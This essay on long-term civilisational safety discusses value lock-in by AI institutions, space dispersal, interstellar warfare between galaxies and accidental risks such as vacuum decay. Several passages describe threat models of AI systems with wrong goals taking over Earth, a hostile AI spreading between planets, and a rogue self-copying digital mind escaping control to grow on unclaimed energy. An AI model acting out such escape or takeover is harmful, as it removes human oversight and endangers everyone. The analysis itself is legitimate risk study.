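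Digital storage makes exact copying possible. Suppose a full description of a society's values takes up 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes), and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. A single copy would collect about a billion errors a year. If the society keeps three copies, compares them every year and corrects each bit by majority vote, about 3,000 errors a year get through. With 11 copies, the chance of losing even one bit in a trillion years is less than one in two million. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the society would have to store them far apart and on different equipment.

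A perfect copy of a constitution doesn't settle how to apply it to a case its writers never imagined. Human judges argue about such cases, and their readings shift over the generations. An AI institution could store the minds that first interpreted the rules and restart them to ask about new cases. Its police and officials would also be AI systems, which do not grow old. If one began to behave differently, the institution could replace it with a copy of the tested original.

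This assumes that developers can build AI systems that reliably pursue chosen goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The institution must also start with enough economic and military power to defeat any rival, and never meet a stronger civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, but leave open whether anyone will choose it. Their argument therefore supports the hopeful claim in its weakest form, which is that maturity makes safety possible.

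Even a secure civilisation might face risk from outside. Shulman puts the remaining risk at around one in a million per century, roughly the chance he gives to an encounter with aliens. His estimate excludes the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone could switch off. If the rate stayed constant, the civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 69 million years and practically no chance of lasting a trillion years.

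### The price of permanence

The same methods would preserve bad values just as well as good ones, because an institution that reverses every departure from its original values also reverses improvements. A European empire that had locked in its values in 1700 would have kept slavery forever.

A locked-in tyranny could pass the safety test while keeping everyone miserable for a million years, because it might never cause large-scale harm in Bostrom's sense. Ord's idea of existential security excludes such a world, because its people would have lost any chance of a good future.

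Lock-in replaces a continuing risk with a one-time risk. Suppose a civilisation without lock-in faces a 0.1 per cent risk of large-scale harm every year, while an attempt at lock-in has a 5 per cent chance of making something terrible permanent. The continuing risk adds up to 5 per cent after a little over 50 years. Over longer periods, lock-in is less likely to lead to disaster, but people could not recover from a terrible lock-in as they could from many disasters that meet Bostrom's threshold.

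A more modest plan would make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction, and leave everything else open to change. That would be much better than making a whole morality permanent, but it would still need an enforcer as strong as a singleton, and someone would have to decide which new machines counted as weapons.

### Spreading out

Dispersal could protect a civilisation without any enforcer. Suppose people live on ten planets, and each planet independently has a 1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on it. The chance that all ten populations die in the same century is one in 10²⁰. But the chance that at least one dies is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if people lived on only one planet. Dispersal would not reduce the risk from a danger that can strike all ten planets together, such as a hostile AI that spreads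 through their communication links.

Ćirković regards space settlement as the only workable way for humanity to survive in the long term. Thorstad accepts that it could greatly reduce natural risks, since an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But he argues that natural risks are a tiny part of existential risk. Ord puts natural risks at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks, so removing them would cut the total by about 0.06 per cent. Settlement might also help with climate change, which Ord puts at one in 1,000.

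Ord and others most fear engineered pandemics and AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad expects that a machine able to take over the Earth could also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people able to infect everyone on Earth could also get their pathogen to a nearby planet. He is probably right about AI, but his case is weaker for disease, because the trip to Mars takes six months or more and would act as a good quarantine.

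Settlements around other stars would be safer, as Ćirković argues, because no disaster could reach them faster than light and they might have years to prepare. Thorstad replies that humanity will not have such settlements for many millennia. If the risk were 20 per cent every century, humanity would have only an 11 per cent chance of surviving the first ten.

That is a good reason to doubt that space settlement will bring humanity to safety, but it matters less once other protections have made a civilisation safe. Such a civilisation could take 10,000 years to disperse, and dispersal is one of the few ways its risk could keep falling after technology stopped improving.

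### Settlements nobody controls

Space settlement may also create new dangers. Thorstad mentions that Deudney and Torres think it would increase existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict.

Any ship fast enough to reach the stars could also be used as a weapon. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 1,000 megatons of explosive, and would still take over 400 years to reach the nearest star.

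Distance also slows diplomacy. A government that sends a question to a settlement 100 light years away waits 200 years for the answer. A projectile launched from there at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 11 years after the light from its launch. Each side would therefore have to judge the other's intentions from information at least a century old. A settlement could also build a weapon that its home planet had banned, centuries before a police fleet could arrive.

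The founders could try to prevent this by sending the same locked-in AI police with every ship. The settlements would then start with the same rules, but they would also share any fault in the police, so dispersal would no longer protect them from it.

### Would interstellar war favour defence?

If settlements could defend themselves easily, they would have less to fear from neighbours they can't control. To examine whether they could, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, in an analysis presented by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Each galaxy is occupied by a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Both civilisations obey the known laws of physics, so neither has wormholes, time machines or faster-than-light travel.

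Lasers would be the most frightening weapon. An attacker that could coordinate its lasers across a whole galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target. Breaking up the Earth takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but his own figures give a millisecond). The victims would get no warning, because no light from the attack would reach them before the beam did.

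The attacker has to aim with old information, though. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach the target. The attacker can predict where a star or planet will be, but not where a habitat will be if it changes course at random. The table shows what happens if the target changes its velocity by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, in an unknown direction. It ignores gravity and assumes a beam 600 kilometres wide. The last column applies to a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light.

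| Distance between enemies | Delay in aiming a beam | How far the target may have moved | Beam shots needed to cover the area | Warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years | 8 years | 250,000 km | 700,000 | 5 months |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 6 million km | 440 million | 11 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ | 280,000 years |

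Projectiles avoid the aiming problem because they can carry sensors and steer towards a moving target. But they are slower than light, so the defender may see them coming and can deflect them instead of destroying them. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, moves a projectile more than 30,000 kilometres off course, over twice the width of the Earth. The projectile can steer back only until its fuel runs out, while the defender's lasers can keep firing. Faster projectiles give less warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning between the two galaxies falls to about 25,000 years.

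An invasion fleet would do worst. It would have to slow down as it approached, so its exhaust would point towards the defenders and be visible for thousands of years. The survivors would then have to fight an entire galaxy's industry without supplies from home.

Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, and that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain. He makes an exception for attackers who value the other side's destruction for its own sake. He stresses that only a civilisation that has dispersed and keeps moving has this advantage. People who live on planets or crowd around stars are easy targets, as everyone on Earth is now.

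Defenders are much less safe at shorter distances. Over four light years, an attacker might well be able to fire 700,000 shots, and the defender would have at most a few months' warning of a projectile. Attackers may already have the advantage in the space around the Earth, where Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking favour them. This is compatible with defenders being safer at longer distances, since satellites near the Earth are close together and mostly follow predictable orbits.

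The analysis also depends heavily on its assumptions. A civilisation millions of years ahead of ours might know of weapons that we would not expect from present physics, including ones that set off a chain reaction in stars or in space itself. Even with known physics, defence may require a sacrifice that the energy figures leave out. Building densely around stars is probably the most productive arrangement, because energy is plentiful there and messages arrive quickly, but a defender would have to give that up permanently.

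Even if the analysis is right, it covers only attacks from outside. Members of a civilisation could still harm one another, and a cruel regime would be as hard to dislodge as a kind one. Wiblin expects each galaxy to belong to whoever settles it first, so the first settlers' values could last almost as long as if someone had locked them in deliberately.

### New minds and drifting values

A mature civilisation may also contain new kinds of actors. A digital mind, one that runs on a computer, could copy itself whenever it had enough hardware. If one such mind wanted to do harm and doubled its numbers every month, it would have more than eight billion copies in under three years. Any count of dangerous actors would therefore quickly go out of date.

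Shulman thinks a safe civilisation could prevent this. He estimates that the Solar System could support trillions of AI systems for every human now alive. If well-behaved systems already used nearly all the available energy, a rogue would have little energy left to grow on and would face overwhelming numbers of AI police. His argument is convincing for a fully occupied solar system. But a rogue that escaped could use unclaimed energy outside it and grow for a long time before anyone reached it.

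Values may also change without anyone going rogue. Each generation, human or digital, could differ slightly from the one before, and a people who had given up war might have descendants who admired it. Random changes would make some settlements more peaceful and others less so, but selection would consistently favour groups that want to expand, because they end up with more members. If one person in a million belonged to a group that grew by 2 per cent a century, while the rest of the population grew by 1 per cent, the group would make up half the population after about 140,000 years.

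A group can want to expand without wanting to kill. While there is empty space, the fastest-growing group can settle it first, and if defence is as strong as Wiblin thinks, it gains little by attacking its neighbours. But selection could weaken defence. A settlement that spends heavily on lasers and keeps its people scattered will probably grow more slowly than one that packs everyone around a bright star, so after many rounds of settlement, most people might descend from those who took the fewest precautions.

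Preventing this would require enforcing a limit on growth or a minimum standard of defence everywhere. The most reliable way to enforce either would be to make it permanent before the first ships leave, but that is when people would know least about the conditions their descendants will face.

### Accidents without ill will

A civilisation could keep its good motives intact and still destroy itself by accident, because a technology carried a hidden risk. Bostrom calls this a Type-0 vulnerability. His strict definition covers only cases in which the people in charge would go ahead with the technology even if they were cooperating fully, because they expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

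The scientists behind the Castle Bravo test of 1954 made such a mistake even though they had allowed for uncertainty. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the lithium isotope they had ignored contributed more energy than the one they had included in their calculations, and the actual yield was almost twice their upper estimate. The explosion destroyed much of their equipment, and its fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

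In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea, which would have ended life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb, ordered calculations, and the scientists concluded that it would not happen. The first test, in 1945, proved them right. Bostrom thinks it lucky that scientists got this calculation right and the Castle Bravo one wrong, rather than the reverse.

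He also asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then ignited, rivalry would have been partly to blame. Better institutions or more peaceful motives could have prevented that disaster, but not one caused purely by a mistake in the calculation.

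Such mistakes can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose physicists put the chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth at one in a billion. If one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the true chance of destruction in those cases averages one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the physicists' estimate. Bostrom makes a similar point about fears that a particle accelerator might create strangelets or a stable black hole. Physicists consider the risk negligible, and if they are wrong, the most likely reason is a hidden flaw in their analysis.

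Technological maturity would prevent most accidents of this kind, since few surprises would be left. But a civilisation could have nearly complete control over nature without knowing what would happen in every extreme experiment. The last unexplored conditions might be the most dangerous, because testing them would mean creating them.

Accidents with familiar technology would continue too. Perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't let people predict the weather a year ahead, and they might not foresee how billions of AI systems would affect each other. The lasers in Wiblin's war could carry power between stars in peacetime, and a steering error lasting a few milliseconds could destroy a planet.

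Dispersal would limit the harm from most such accidents, but not from the worst one that physicists have considered. If empty space is not in its most stable state, an experiment might shift a small region into a more stable state. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The only places to escape would be those so distant that the expansion of the universe kept the change from ever reaching them.

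Bostrom points out that caution by the first people to reach a dangerous technology helps only if nobody less careful reaches it later. A mature civilisation that discovered a fatal experiment would therefore have to prevent everyone from ever performing it, including settlers whose ancestors had left thousands of years before.
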